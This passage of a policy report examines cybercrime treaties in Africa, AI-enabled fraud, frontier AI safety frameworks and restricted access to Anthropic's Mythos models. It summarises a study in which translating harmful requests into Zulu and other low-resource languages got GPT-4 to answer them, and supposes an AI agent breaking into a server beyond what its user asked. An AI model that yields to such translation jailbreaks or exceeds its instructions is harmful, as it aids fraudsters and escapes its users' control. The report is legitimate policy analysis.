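| **Party to Budapest** | 6: Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Mauritius, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda | 7: Benin, Cabo Verde, Cameroon, São Tomé and Príncipe, Senegal, Sierra Leone, Tunisia |
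| **Not a party to Budapest** | 17: Algeria, Angola, Burkina Faso, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Djibouti, Egypt, Guinea-Bissau, Libya, Madagascar, Mali, Mozambique, Namibia, South Africa, Tanzania, Togo, Uganda, Zimbabwe | 24, including the Central African Republic, Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia, South Sudan and Zambia |

The 24 countries outside both treaties include some of Africa's most fragile states, but also Botswana, Kenya and Seychelles, which have much stronger institutions. Weak capacity therefore can't be the only reason for staying out. Kenya's absence may matter most for fraud, because so much mobile money passes through the country.

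American companies hold much of the evidence in fraud cases, which is another problem for the 17 states that have signed only the UN convention. The United States is a party to Budapest but has not signed the UN convention, and *Dispatch from Hanoi* (Anjum, 2025) argues that its absence would substantially limit the new treaty's impact. A Nigerian investigator can already use Budapest to ask for the preservation of an American email account. A Ugandan investigator can't, and would still have no treaty route to the account if the UN convention took effect. Some of the 17, such as Egypt and South Africa, have bilateral agreements with the United States, but these don't replace a network of contact points available around the clock.

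The UN convention could still be valuable for crimes that cross African borders. If Togo and Burkina Faso both ratified it, police in Lomé could request evidence from Ouagadougou under common rules. It would also link African countries to China, Cambodia and other Asian countries outside the Budapest Convention. Those links may be its most useful addition, since groups with ties to Asia have run scam centres in Africa.

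### Does joining change what investigators do?

Most African countries already have the law that a treaty would require, at least in outline. In INTERPOL's latest survey, 30 of the 36 responding countries (83%) had a cybercrime law. But 34 reported insufficient forensic tools, so at least 28 had a law without enough equipment to use it properly. Police in these countries may, for example, have the authority to search a phone but be unable to unlock it.

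Joining a treaty doesn't solve this problem, and the benefit of joining probably depends on how well a country has solved it already. A simple formula shows why:

share of cases with foreign evidence = share in which police send a usable request × share of requests answered in time

Suppose police in one country send a usable request in 10% of cross-border cases, and police in another do so in 50%. Suppose also that a treaty raises the share of requests that foreign states answer in time from 20% to 60%.

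| | Without the treaty | With the treaty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker police (10% send requests) | 2% | 6% | 4 points |
| Stronger police (50% send requests) | 10% | 30% | 20 points |

The treaty triples the number of solved requests per 100 cases in both countries, but the increase is five times as large in the country with stronger police. If the real numbers are similar, membership alone would help weak states a little but widen the gap between them and stronger ones.

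Training could help close the gaps. African governments pushed for clearer obligations on capacity building in the UN negotiations, and CADE's *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi* lists stronger support for developing countries among the treaty's main provisions. The value of that support depends on funding that nobody has to provide until the treaty takes effect, and perhaps not even then. Countries can help each other bilaterally in the meantime. Britain and Nigeria, for instance, have set up a joint team to work on cybercrime cases.

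Police also cooperate without a common treaty. Angola and Zambia both took part in INTERPOL's Operation Serengeti 2.0 in 2025, when neither was a party to the Budapest Convention and the UN convention was not yet open for signature. However, a tip from foreign police can lead to a raid even if the tip is inadmissible at trial. Treaties should therefore make more difference to convictions than to the arrests that INTERPOL reports.

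Nobody seems to have published a study of response times or prosecutions in African countries before and after they joined the Budapest Convention. More than half of the African parties joined in April 2024 or later, so their cases have had little time to reach court. But because countries joined at different times, a good study would be possible. Researchers could compare the seven recent members with Kenya, Malawi, Mozambique and Seychelles, which had been invited but had not joined by June 2026. These four are a fairer comparison than countries that never showed interest.

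Such a study would need to record:

- how many urgent preservation requests each country sends and receives;
- the median time to a useful reply;
- how often the data still exist when the request arrives;
- how many convictions rely on evidence from abroad.

Even this comparison could make the treaty look useless, because countries usually bring their laws into line before they join and some of the benefit may appear then. Researchers should therefore also look for a change when each new law took effect.

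Until someone does this work, the case for joining a treaty rests on how treaties are meant to help. That case is strong for countries whose police already find foreign leads but can't follow them, and weak where police can't get records from a phone company in their own capital within weeks.

### The objection from human rights

Governments can use the same powers to find critics that investigators use to catch fraudsters. Human-rights organisations object most strongly to the UN convention, and their argument applies even when the convention is read correctly.

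Anjum notes that the convention leaves much of the definition of cybercrime to national law. Those laws vary widely, and some cover speech. The convention's rules on sharing electronic evidence apply to the crimes it lists and to other "serious crimes", meaning any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government can therefore bring an offence within those rules by giving it a maximum sentence of four years or more.

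If a journalist reports that a minister has taken bribes, her government might charge her with spreading false information online, an offence that could carry five years in prison. If her emails are on a server in a neighbouring country, prosecutors can ask for them under the convention. The neighbour may refuse, but if it has a similar law, she is not protected by dual criminality, the condition that the act be a crime in both countries. That condition offers less protection as more countries adopt broad offences.

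According to Anjum, critics worry most about articles 28 to 31, on access to electronic evidence; articles 43 to 45, on cross-border cooperation; and article 22(2), which could encourage states to claim jurisdiction over people abroad. Tennant adds that the safeguards on these powers rely on national courts, which may be weak.

Strengthening the police but not the courts can make some people less safe. Institutions too weak to protect people from fraud may also be too weak to protect them from the police. A government can buy surveillance equipment in a year, but it takes much longer to build courts that will stop it from using that equipment on journalists.

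African experience gives the objection weight. Chatham House cites a 2020 judgment in which a regional court found that parts of Nigeria's Cybercrime Act could limit privacy and free speech online. During the UN negotiations, Nigeria wanted to add offences from its own law, such as cyber stalking and cyber terrorism. Zambia's 2025 law raises the same concerns because its ban on "false information" is vague and its checks on surveillance are weak.

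Zambia also shows the limits of the argument, because governments don't need a treaty to write bad laws or misuse them at home. Zambia was outside the Budapest Convention when it passed that law, and it had not signed the UN convention by early September 2026. The treaty adds the possibility that such governments will get help from abroad, which matters most to exiles and to people who keep their data on foreign servers because they don't trust their own government.

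#### Can safeguards solve the problem?

Supporters reply that negotiators already addressed many of these concerns. The final text is much narrower than the drafts from Russia, which started the process. It includes general human-rights safeguards, and a state can refuse to hand over data if it suspects political persecution. Meduza points out that the treaty requires states only to be able to help with individual requests, not to intercept and store everyone's internet traffic. Tennant takes the broad range of signatories to mean that formerly suspicious governments now think the benefits outweigh the risks.

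These protections are real, but most of them depend on the state that receives a request. The right to refuse works best when a government that abuses its powers sends a request to one that doesn't. A German prosecutor may well refuse to help find a dissident, but a government that also imprisons dissidents may agree to help, and nothing obliges it to refuse.

There is also little outside enforcement. All three states that have ratified the UN convention rejected the clause that would let another party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. Governments have not agreed on how far independent organisations may take part in the conference that will oversee the treaty. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that the disputed proposals include restrictions on mentioning the situation in particular countries.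 Such restrictions would make it hard to discuss abuses.

Anjum considers the Budapest Convention's safeguards more robust, partly because the European Court of Human Rights provides oversight. That oversight helps less in Africa, because the court can judge how Germany answers a Ghanaian request but can't hear a Ghanaian's case against Ghana. Nigeria is a party to the convention, but its national law still goes well beyond the treaty's offences. The more relevant protection for Nigerians came from West Africa's regional court.

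The objection is a better reason to attach conditions to joining than to stay out of every treaty, because fraud victims also have rights. African governments could limit cybercrime offences to attacks on systems, fraud and similar harms, and require a judge's approval for interception. They could also publish how many foreign requests they make, receive and refuse, which would make it easier to see whether investigators mainly use the treaties against thieves.

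### How far the treaties reach crimes committed with AI

All three treaties can cover AI-enabled crime without mentioning AI because they define offences mainly by what someone does to a computer system, to data or to a victim. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write false invoices still commits fraud, and a user who orders an AI agent to break into a bank's computers is still responsible for the break-in. Anjum and Abdalla make this point about the UN convention, whose wording is technologically neutral.

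The offences in cybercrime treaties require intent, which is harder to prove when an AI agent does something its user never specified. If someone tells an agent to collect a company's customer list and the agent breaks into a server to get it, a prosecutor would have to show that the user intended the break-in, or at least knew it would probably happen. Courts already deal with similar questions when one person hires another to commit a crime, but they have little experience with cases where software carries out the act.

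The Budapest and UN conventions also cover people who supply tools for crime, if the tools are primarily designed or adapted for that purpose. Someone who sells AI-written ransomware clearly meets this test, while the developer of a general chatbot doesn't, even if criminals use it. A freely downloadable model that someone has retrained to help with intrusions is a less clear case, and whether it meets the test might depend on how the seller advertised it.

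Evidence may be a bigger problem than definitions. If the suspects in Ghana's November attacks used an American company's AI model, the company's records might show what they asked it to do. Ghana could use the Budapest Convention to request that those records be preserved. But if the suspects ran an open-weight model on their own computer, no company would have such records, and investigators would have to find and unlock the computer.

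Some governments nevertheless want new offences. In January 2027 UN members will meet to consider negotiating a supplementary protocol to a convention that has not yet taken effect. China has proposed making it a crime to use AI to intentionally spread false information. Russia's proposal covers the criminal use of AI, extremism, some historical content and, in a catch-all clause, other unlawful acts that cause substantial harm. Either proposal would bring the treaty closer to covering the speech offences that its negotiators kept out.

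The European Union, Norway, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have urged restraint. Norway asks whether technology materially changes the nature, scale or impact of the conduct, and whether existing treaties already deal with it. AI-enabled fraud might pass the first part of this test, because AI makes fraud much cheaper to attempt. It fails the second, because fraud is already an offence under both the Budapest Convention and the UN convention.

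One Chinese proposal addresses a gap that does matter to fraud victims by allowing states to hold providers of advertising, payment and technical services liable if they knew, or should have known, that criminals were using them. Kenya's High Court did something similar without a treaty in the Kariuki case, when it made a telecom company and a bank pay for ignoring warning signs. National courts and regulators can extend that principle to other companies now, and can define "should have known" more carefully than 190 governments negotiating a treaty are likely to.

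## Do AI companies' safety commitments protect these countries?

AI companies' safety commitments give African countries some protection against catastrophes, but hardly any against the fraud and ransomware they already face. The companies wrote these commitments with dangers such as biological weapons in mind, and OpenAI's threshold for economic damage is larger than the yearly output of all but a few African economies. In 2026 companies also restricted access to their best models for finding and exploiting software flaws. This probably slowed attackers everywhere, but the first defenders to get these models were mostly in rich countries, and a published list of recipient countries includes none in Africa.

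### What the companies promised

The current commitments date from a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that 16 companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

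Each company agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" and to explain when a risk would be "deemed intolerable" (*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*). The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not reduce its risks enough (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds. In a parallel agreement, 27 governments said they would develop shared thresholds, including for models that help people build biological or chemical weapons (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*).

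The frameworks that followed differ in what they cover. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 has four thresholds:

- a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- a model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones;
- an AI system with access to sensitive assets could carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely;
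- AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, above all in AI itself.

None of the four concerns cyberattacks or fraud. Anthropic points to its separate Usage Policy for harms that fall short of catastrophe.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) tracks cybersecurity, alongside biological and chemical weapons and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) has thresholds for cyberattacks and for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour. Two laws, the European Union's AI Act (2024) and California's SB 53 (2025), set their own definitions.

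| Framework or law | Harm it is meant to prevent | Does it cover cybercrime? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | No threshold for it |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Yes, for attacks on that scale |
| Google DeepMind | Harm on a "severe scale", without a fixed figure | Yes, for attacks on that scale |
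| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property losses, from one incident | Yes, if a model carries out an attack or theft without meaningful human oversight |
| EU AI Act | A "significant impact on the Union market" from a model's reach or its effects on safety, rights or society | Yes, if the effects are large enough |

Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold comes closest to covering ordinary fraud, because a long romance or investment scam is a form of manipulation. But a scam that takes $200 from each victim would have to reach an enormous number of people for its scale to count as severe.

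Anthropic's promise has also become more conditional. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy required the company to pause if its safeguards weren't ready in time. Since February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace.

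That is a serious argument, and a pause by one company might achieve little. But countries with no influence over any of the competitors can rely on the promise less than before. Anthropic still commits to some things regardless of what its rivals do, including publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. A regulator in Accra can read that report, though it may contain little about the problems that regulator faces.

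### A threshold larger than the economy

OpenAI's figure for economic damage, "hundreds of billions" of dollars, means at least $200 billion. Kenya's economy produces about $120 billion a year, so an attack that stopped all economic activity there for a year and killed nobody would fall short of that figure. In Africa, only South Africa, Egypt, Algeria and Nigeria have economies larger than $200 billion.

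The 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica cost an estimated $1.7 billion. That was 2.3% of the country's GDP but less than 1% of $200 billion, the low end of OpenAI's threshold. A loss of 2.3% of GDP in the United States would be almost $700 billion, well over the threshold.

A threshold could instead be a share of a country's GDP:

relative threshold = share of GDP × the country's GDP

For the United States, $200 billion is about 0.67% of GDP. The same share would be $800 million in Kenya and about $490 million in Costa Rica. The 2022 attack on Costa Rica would have counted as severe, at more than three times that threshold. But in São Tomé and Príncipe the threshold would be only about $5 million, which a single large bank theft could reach. No company would hold back a model used by hundreds of millions of people over a loss of that size, and it probably shouldn't. A workable relative threshold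 would also need a minimum, such as a number of people who lose access to money, electricity or hospital care.

For the strongest models, however, the absolute dollar figure may matter less than it seems, because the companies' thresholds are about what a model can do, not what has happened in a particular country. A model that could cause $200 billion of damage in the United States could probably also shut down Kenya's payment system, so safeguards that OpenAI adds because of the danger to the United States would protect Kenyans too.

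Companies' safety commitments work less well for models that are dangerous only to people with weak defences. Suppose a model raises an offender's chance of breaking into a poorly protected ministry from 5% to 30%, but the chance of breaking into a large American bank only from 0.1% to 0.2%. Damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars is possible only if large, well-protected organisations are breached, so a company checking for damage on that scale could reasonably conclude that the model is safe to release, even though it puts the ministry at much greater risk. The criminals whom Anthropic had caught by August 2026 were using its less capable models, which suggests that much of the present danger comes from models other than the most capable ones.

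Fraud falls below the thresholds for a different reason. It consists of many small losses. At INTERPOL's highest estimate, $5 billion a year, direct cybercrime damage in Africa would take 40 years to reach $200 billion. California's threshold is much lower, at $1 billion, but it applies to a single incident. Ghana's Cyber Security Authority recorded losses of about $18 million in total in the first nine months of 2026, less than 2% of that threshold.

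Leaving fraud out of a framework for catastrophes may be the right choice. A request to write a fraudulent message often looks like a request to write an ordinary one, and withholding a model because some people use it for fraud would also take it from the larger number who use it to recognise scams. AI companies instead forbid fraud in their terms of use and ban the offenders they find. These bans come after someone has used the model on victims, whereas a framework's thresholds require a company to act before it releases a model. Because the framework doesn't cover fraud, a company can keep every commitment in it even if fraud committed with its models doubles.

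### Whose harm counts under the law

The European Union places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". They must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the European authorities. The law defines a systemic risk as one with a significant impact on the Union market, including effects on public health, safety and fundamental rights. If a model made mobile money fraud much worse in Kenya but had no noticeable effect in Europe, it would be hard to argue that this harm alone met the definition.

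African users may still benefit indirectly. The EU duties apply to a model as a whole, and a developer that has built a safeguard for European customers has little reason to remove it for Kenyan ones. This helps with risks that both places share, but EU regulators don't have to ask about USSD menus, mobile money agents or SIM cards registered in false names. Kenyan regulators also have no right to see the incident reports.

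The gaps in company frameworks can also pass into law. GovAI notes that these frameworks served as a foundation for the EU AI Act and for state laws in California and New York. If companies left out harms in Africa when they chose which dangers to measure, legislators who started from the companies' lists would probably miss them too.

In *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma*, an opinion piece in Modern Diplomacy, Tuhu Nugraha calls this a problem of representation. He argues that countries outside the small group that builds and tests frontier models have little say in "what counts as harm, where thresholds are set". The article has no data on outcomes, but the arithmetic above supports him on thresholds, since a Kenyan or Costa Rican negotiator would have been unlikely to propose a figure larger than the national economy.

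### Do safeguards work in African languages?

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add classifiers, which are smaller programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers. The training and the classifiers both depend on examples, most of which are in English, so a safeguard that works well in English could work badly in Zulu.

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 refuses harmful requests in less-used languages. They translated 520 harmful requests from English with Google Translate, gave them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back. Fewer than 1% of the requests got a harmful answer in English, compared with 53% in Zulu. 79% got one in at least one of four less-used languages, including Zulu.

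Anybody could exploit the weakness the experiment found, since an offender in London needs only a free translation tool to ask in Zulu. The experiment is also three years old. GPT-4 is several generations behind the models of late 2026, and developers have known about the problem since the paper came out, so the 53% figure is not a reliable description of current models.

For Africans, a more important question is whether a model will help write a scam in their own language. This depends on how often the model refuses and on how well it writes:

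useful harmful answers = share of requests it does not refuse × share of answers good enough to use

With invented numbers, the two can pull in opposite directions:

| | Not refused | Good enough to use | Useful to a fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Hausa, older model | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Hausa, newer model | 50% | 80% | 40% |

The older model's limited Hausa makes its poor safeguards harder to notice. When a developer improves the model's Hausa without improving its refusals, the model becomes four times as useful to a fraudster. Safety tests in a language therefore matter most when models become good at that language.

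AI companies have made one relevant promise. At India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, which drew delegations from more than 100 countries according to Modern Diplomacy, they voluntarily agreed to strengthen their evaluations in more languages and local settings. The promise covers only testing, so a company could keep it and still release a model that did badly.

A useful test would give current models the same fraud requests in English, Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Amharic, and have native speakers judge whether the answers would deceive them. It should include requests that look innocent, such as one for a polite text message about a transfer sent by mistake. If a model writes this message in every language, its safeguards have no language gap but do little to protect victims.

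### Who got the strongest hacking models

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not release the model to the public because it was too good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. Anthropic made this decision even though its safety policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. It gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

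| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models |
|---|---|
| April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, a version with safeguards; vetted partners get Mythos 5 |
| Between June and November | A US export-control order suspends access to both; Anthropic later restores Mythos 5 to some American organisations |
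| November | Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 |

Reports of the first group's size range from 40 to 50, probably because some leave out the 12 main partners. According to Chatham House, the partners were mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 unnamed organisations joined them. Soon afterwards, OpenAI made a limited release of its own model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, giving the European Commission access and offering "trusted access" to defenders whose identity it had verified.

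South African banks noticed at once that they did not have access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Graham Lee, who runs Capitec, the country's largest retail bank by number of customers, told TechCentral in April that the bank had formally applied for access and was in direct talks with Anthropic. Standard Bank, which employs more than 350 security specialists, was following the model through public information and its technology partners. The South African Reserve Bank said only that it was "monitoring developments".

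The June expansion was international but not very broad. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not name the new partners. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* repeats a Financial Times list of countries: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, eight countries in continental Europe, India, Japan and South Korea. India is the only one that isn't rich, and none is in Africa. The list has 15 countries, or 16 with the United States. Anthropic said "more than 15", so the list may be nearly complete, but it could still omit an African partner.

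Capitec may have had access to Mythos for months without saying so. SecurityWeek lists nine partners that have identified themselves, including the British telecom company BT and several security firms. One of the nine, TrendAI, supplies INTERPOL with much of its African data. An African bank that buys TrendAI's products could therefore benefit from Mythos without having access to it.

One of Anthropic's reasons for choosing partners resembles the thresholds in the frameworks. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Only four African countries have that many inhabitants. A payment system that every adult in Ghana or Kenya depends on could not meet this standard. The choice is a sensible way to protect the most people with 200 places, but it puts small countries last, however badly an attack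 would hurt them.

Since then, access has come to depend less on being selected and more on applying. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites security teams to apply through its Cyber Verification Program and names no eligible or excluded countries. In *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, Thailand's national CERT, ThaiCERT, told local organisations how to apply. African CERTs could publish similar guidance at almost no cost. It is unclear whether a small team in Lomé or Lilongwe would pass the vetting, because Anthropic does not publish how many applicants it accepts from each country.

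Price is unlikely to keep a bank from using Mythos 5.2, which costs $8 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $40 per million of output. A scan that reads 50 million tokens of a bank's software and writes 5 million would cost $600. A thorough review might need many such scans, but it would still cost little compared with one security specialist's salary.

#### Access can disappear

Foreign defenders may worry more about US export controls than about the vetting. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and when Anthropic announced the return of Mythos 5, it mentioned only "a set of US organizations". A foreign hospital or central bank that had built its defences around Mythos 5 would have suddenly lost access because of the US government's order.

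Chatham House had warned shortly before that closeness to the United States or China "does not guarantee access" to the best models in a crisis. The US government is in a much stronger position. In early June President Trump signed an order asking developers to let American agencies test models for 30 days before release. Compliance is voluntary, but the same account mentions no similar arrangement for any African government.

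Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new centre of power, with AI companies helping to decide which defenders get the best tools. The companies may choose well, but a bank they turn down has nowhere to appeal.

### Does the head start help those left out?

Supporters of restricted access argue that it protects everyone. According to Anthropic, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. When the maker of a phone's operating system fixes a flaw, a trader in Bolgatanga gets the same fix as a banker in New York, if her phone still receives updates and she installs them. Lee, whose bank was still waiting for access, told TechCentral that giving defenders the model first was "a very good thing".

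The argument is weaker in Africa because that condition about updates often isn't met there. INTERPOL reports that the Shadowserver Foundation found more than 6,000 exploitable vulnerabilities on the continent in 2025. Attackers most often targeted old or unpatched routers, vulnerable VPNs (which give staff remote access to a network) and badly configured document platforms. These weaknesses were already public, and fixes presumably existed for many of them, so finding another 10,000 flaws doesn't help a ministry that hasn't installed last year's updates.

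It could even make things worse for a while. A security update shows attackers where the flaw was, because they can compare the old version of a program with the new one, and AI makes this comparison faster. Lee said that banks used to have months to install updates, then weeks, and that the time was still shrinking. The effect is much larger on an organisation that updates slowly, as these invented numbers show:

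| | Bank that updates after 10 days | Hospital that updates after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Days exposed if attackers need 60 days | 0 | 30 |
| Days exposed if attackers need 5 days | 5 | 85 |

Faster attackers add five days of danger for the bank and 55 for the hospital, although both receive the same update on the same day. This is one of the clearer ways AI could do more harm where technical capacity is low, but it is a prediction based on how updates work. Researchers could test it by comparing how quickly attackers exploit newly announced flaws in different countries before and after April 2026.

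Being excluded from Mythos hardly matters for an organisation like this hospital. An ordinary scanner can find an outdated router, but the hospital has nobody to replace it. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and fixing flaws, not finding them. If a model reports 1,000 possible flaws and each takes a person four hours to check and fix, that is about two years' work for one employee. Giving a CERT with three staff access to such a model would add to the work it already can't do.

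#### Who is really harmed by exclusion

Exclusion matters more to organisations that write their own software. No partner in California will scan the code of a Ghanaian payment provider or a Kenyan mobile money service, so the upstream fixes won't cover it. These organisations also hold a lot of customers' money. Lee thought Mythos stood out for its ability to combine several small weaknesses into one attack, which is a danger wherever a bank has connected old systems to new ones.

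FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos*, a guide for people who work on financial services for the poor, finds it unclear whether the protections from Project Glasswing will ever reach microfinance lenders and mobile money operators. It describes a July 2024 attack in India, when ransomware hit one technology company that served hundreds of small banks, and customers of nearly 300 institutions could not make digital payments or withdraw cash. The guide also cites the International Monetary Fund's finding that rules on financial cybersecurity in poorer countries are often inadequate.

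The Indian case also suggests a cheap remedy. Giving Mythos to the common supplier of 300 small banks could protect them all, whereas giving it to each bank would achieve little because few of them could use it. The same approach may work in Ghana, where the attacks of November 2026 probably came through a payment service provider. A few dozen well-chosen companies might cover most digital payments in Africa, although nobody has published a count.

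Excluded defenders have alternatives. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Fable 5 reached the public less than three months after Anthropic had judged Mythos too dangerous for public release. But Fable 5's safeguards redirect some high-risk cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A defender who asks whether attackers could exploit a flaw may therefore get a weaker answer than a vetted competitor would. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced $35 million in credits for work on open-source software. This could help African organisations more than access to Mythos would, because many of them depend on open-source software that has few paid maintainers.

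#### How long restriction can last

The head start is temporary. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards. If open-weight models continued to trail by the lag the AI Security Institute had recently measured, one would match the April version of Mythos between August and November 2026.

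The first partners would have had four to seven months to find and fix their flaws. Organisations that joined in June had two months less. A bank that first gets access in December may have had no head start. Excluded defenders therefore lose most of the benefit through delay, even if Anthropic eventually accepts them all.

Once a strong open model exists, nobody can stop an African CERT or an offender from using it. Defenders would need suitable computers and someone who can run the model, but not a company's permission. Their success would then depend on how quickly they fix the vulnerabilities it finds, and staffing and software updates are already a problem.

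None of these restrictions affects most fraud. The freely downloadable models that wrote the emails in the German phishing trial were far weaker than Mythos, and no company can recall them. A fraudster in Accra or Phnom Penh doesn't need a frontier model to write a convincing message, so even perfect restrictions on access would leave mobile money customers about as exposed as before.

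## What could global AI governance do about it?

Governments acting together could help most by paying for ordinary defences and by making international companies bear more of the cost of fraud. Better tests of AI models in African languages would be cheap and useful, though they would prevent few thefts. International action can give national authorities money, data and bargaining power, but those authorities still have to freeze accounts and arrest offenders themselves.

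### The argument from fairness

A few companies and countries profit from AI, while others that had little say in its development suffer some of the harm. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) repeats an estimate that Africa accounts for less than 0.5% of the world's production of machine-learning and large language models. Those who profit arguably owe something to those who are harmed, even if some of the people harmed also use AI, just as a factory that pollutes a river owes something to the villages downstream.

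It is much harder to say how much AI developers owe. In simplified form:

fair contribution = losses × share that AI added × share of the added losses that developers could have prevented

INTERPOL's highest estimate of direct cybercrime damage in Africa is $5 billion a year. If AI caused 10% of that damage and developers could have prevented a fifth of AI's share, they would owe $100 million a year. Both fractions are invented, and if each were a fifth as large, developers would owe $4 million a year.

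Many of the offenders are also African, and Africans benefit from AI, for example when they use it to recognise scams. Fairness therefore supports asking AI companies and the countries that host them to contribute, but not to compensate victims fully for every fraud. This argument doesn't depend on Africans suffering more than other people, so it could hold even if the claim about weak institutions were false.

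### The argument from shared interest

Offenders in countries with weak enforcement can harm victims anywhere, so rich countries may protect their own citizens by paying for police abroad. People who make this argument often add that protection is only as good as its weakest part, just as a dyke lets water in wherever the wall is lowest. If fraud worked the same way, donors should always help the country with the weakest police, and improvements elsewhere would achieve nothing.

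But offenders don't seem to gather in the weakest states, although some do move when police put pressure on them, as the groups behind scam centres in Southeast Asia have done. A more realistic formula is:

harm prevented = harm done from a country × share of offenders whom police stop there × (1 − share of those who start again elsewhere)

Suppose offenders in one country do $100 million of harm a year, better policing stops 30% of them from operating there, and half of those move abroad and carry on. The net gain is $15 million. If the neighbouring countries improve their policing at the same time and only a fifth can move, the gain rises to $24 million. This is a good reason for countries to act together, but nobody seems to have measured how many offenders move.

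The dyke is a better comparison for a single connected system, where one weak point can expose the rest. In Ghana, one breached payment provider may have exposed banks whose own security was good.

The arguments from fairness and shared interest also support protecting different victims. An American donor that wants to protect American companies will pay to stop email fraud from Nigeria or South Africa. It has no such reason to stop a group in Tanzania that robs only Tanzanians, or whoever emptied Diana's wallet in Bolgatanga. Donor money could even harm local victims if it moves a small unit's best detectives onto foreign cases. The case for protecting African mobile money customers therefore depends mainly on fairness and on their own governments' duty to them.

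### Who takes part now

Kenya is the only African country among the ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test AI models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined published records of what each member did in three joint tests.

| Joint test | Leaders | Kenya's documented role |
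|---|---|---|
| November 2024, pilot | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | None, but the report names only the leaders |
| February 2025, multilingual part | Singapore | Labelled and analysed answers in Kiswahili (Swahili) |
| July 2025, AI agents | Singapore, United Kingdom | Built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation; translated and labelled data |

Kenyan researchers brought fraud into an international safety test. But Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of the exercises, so national wealth alone does not explain the division of work. The records cannot show whether either country wanted a larger role. In the July test, automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, so a model could help a Swahili-speaking fraudster and still be scored as safe.

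Sources differ on whether Africa has its own AI safety institute. Segun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it had none. Adan and colleagues describe a Kenyan institute with a permanent team and a mandate of several years, but no documented computing resources dedicated to its work. The two groups may have been writing at different times or defining "safety institute" differently.

Many more countries can take part through the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarise research on AI, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. All 54 African member states can speak at the Dialogue. Panel members serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make binding rules or fund police laboratories.

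The African Union's 2024 Continental AI Strategy sets out 15 areas of action, including technical standards for safe and secure AI. It also proposes an annual safety conference and an expert group on peace and security, and the African Union has since appointed advisers for that purpose. Member states have to do most of the remaining work. Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* likewise argues that global AI governance is necessary but not sufficient without national commitments and strong state institutions.

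Some states have begun to build such institutions. Rwanda approved a national AI agency in June 2026, according to *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency* (Whitehead, 2026). *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that Eswatini's standards authority launched a safety centre with a partner organisation that October. The centre will start with the authority's internal operations, and its testing laboratory is still a proposal.

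### How much attention do African governments pay to AI safety?

Segun and colleagues found concrete work on AI safety in 11 of 41 African countries (26.8%). Their data come from the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose researchers looked for government frameworks, government actions and work by organisations outside government. A country counted if it had evidence of any one of these, and only Kenya had all three.

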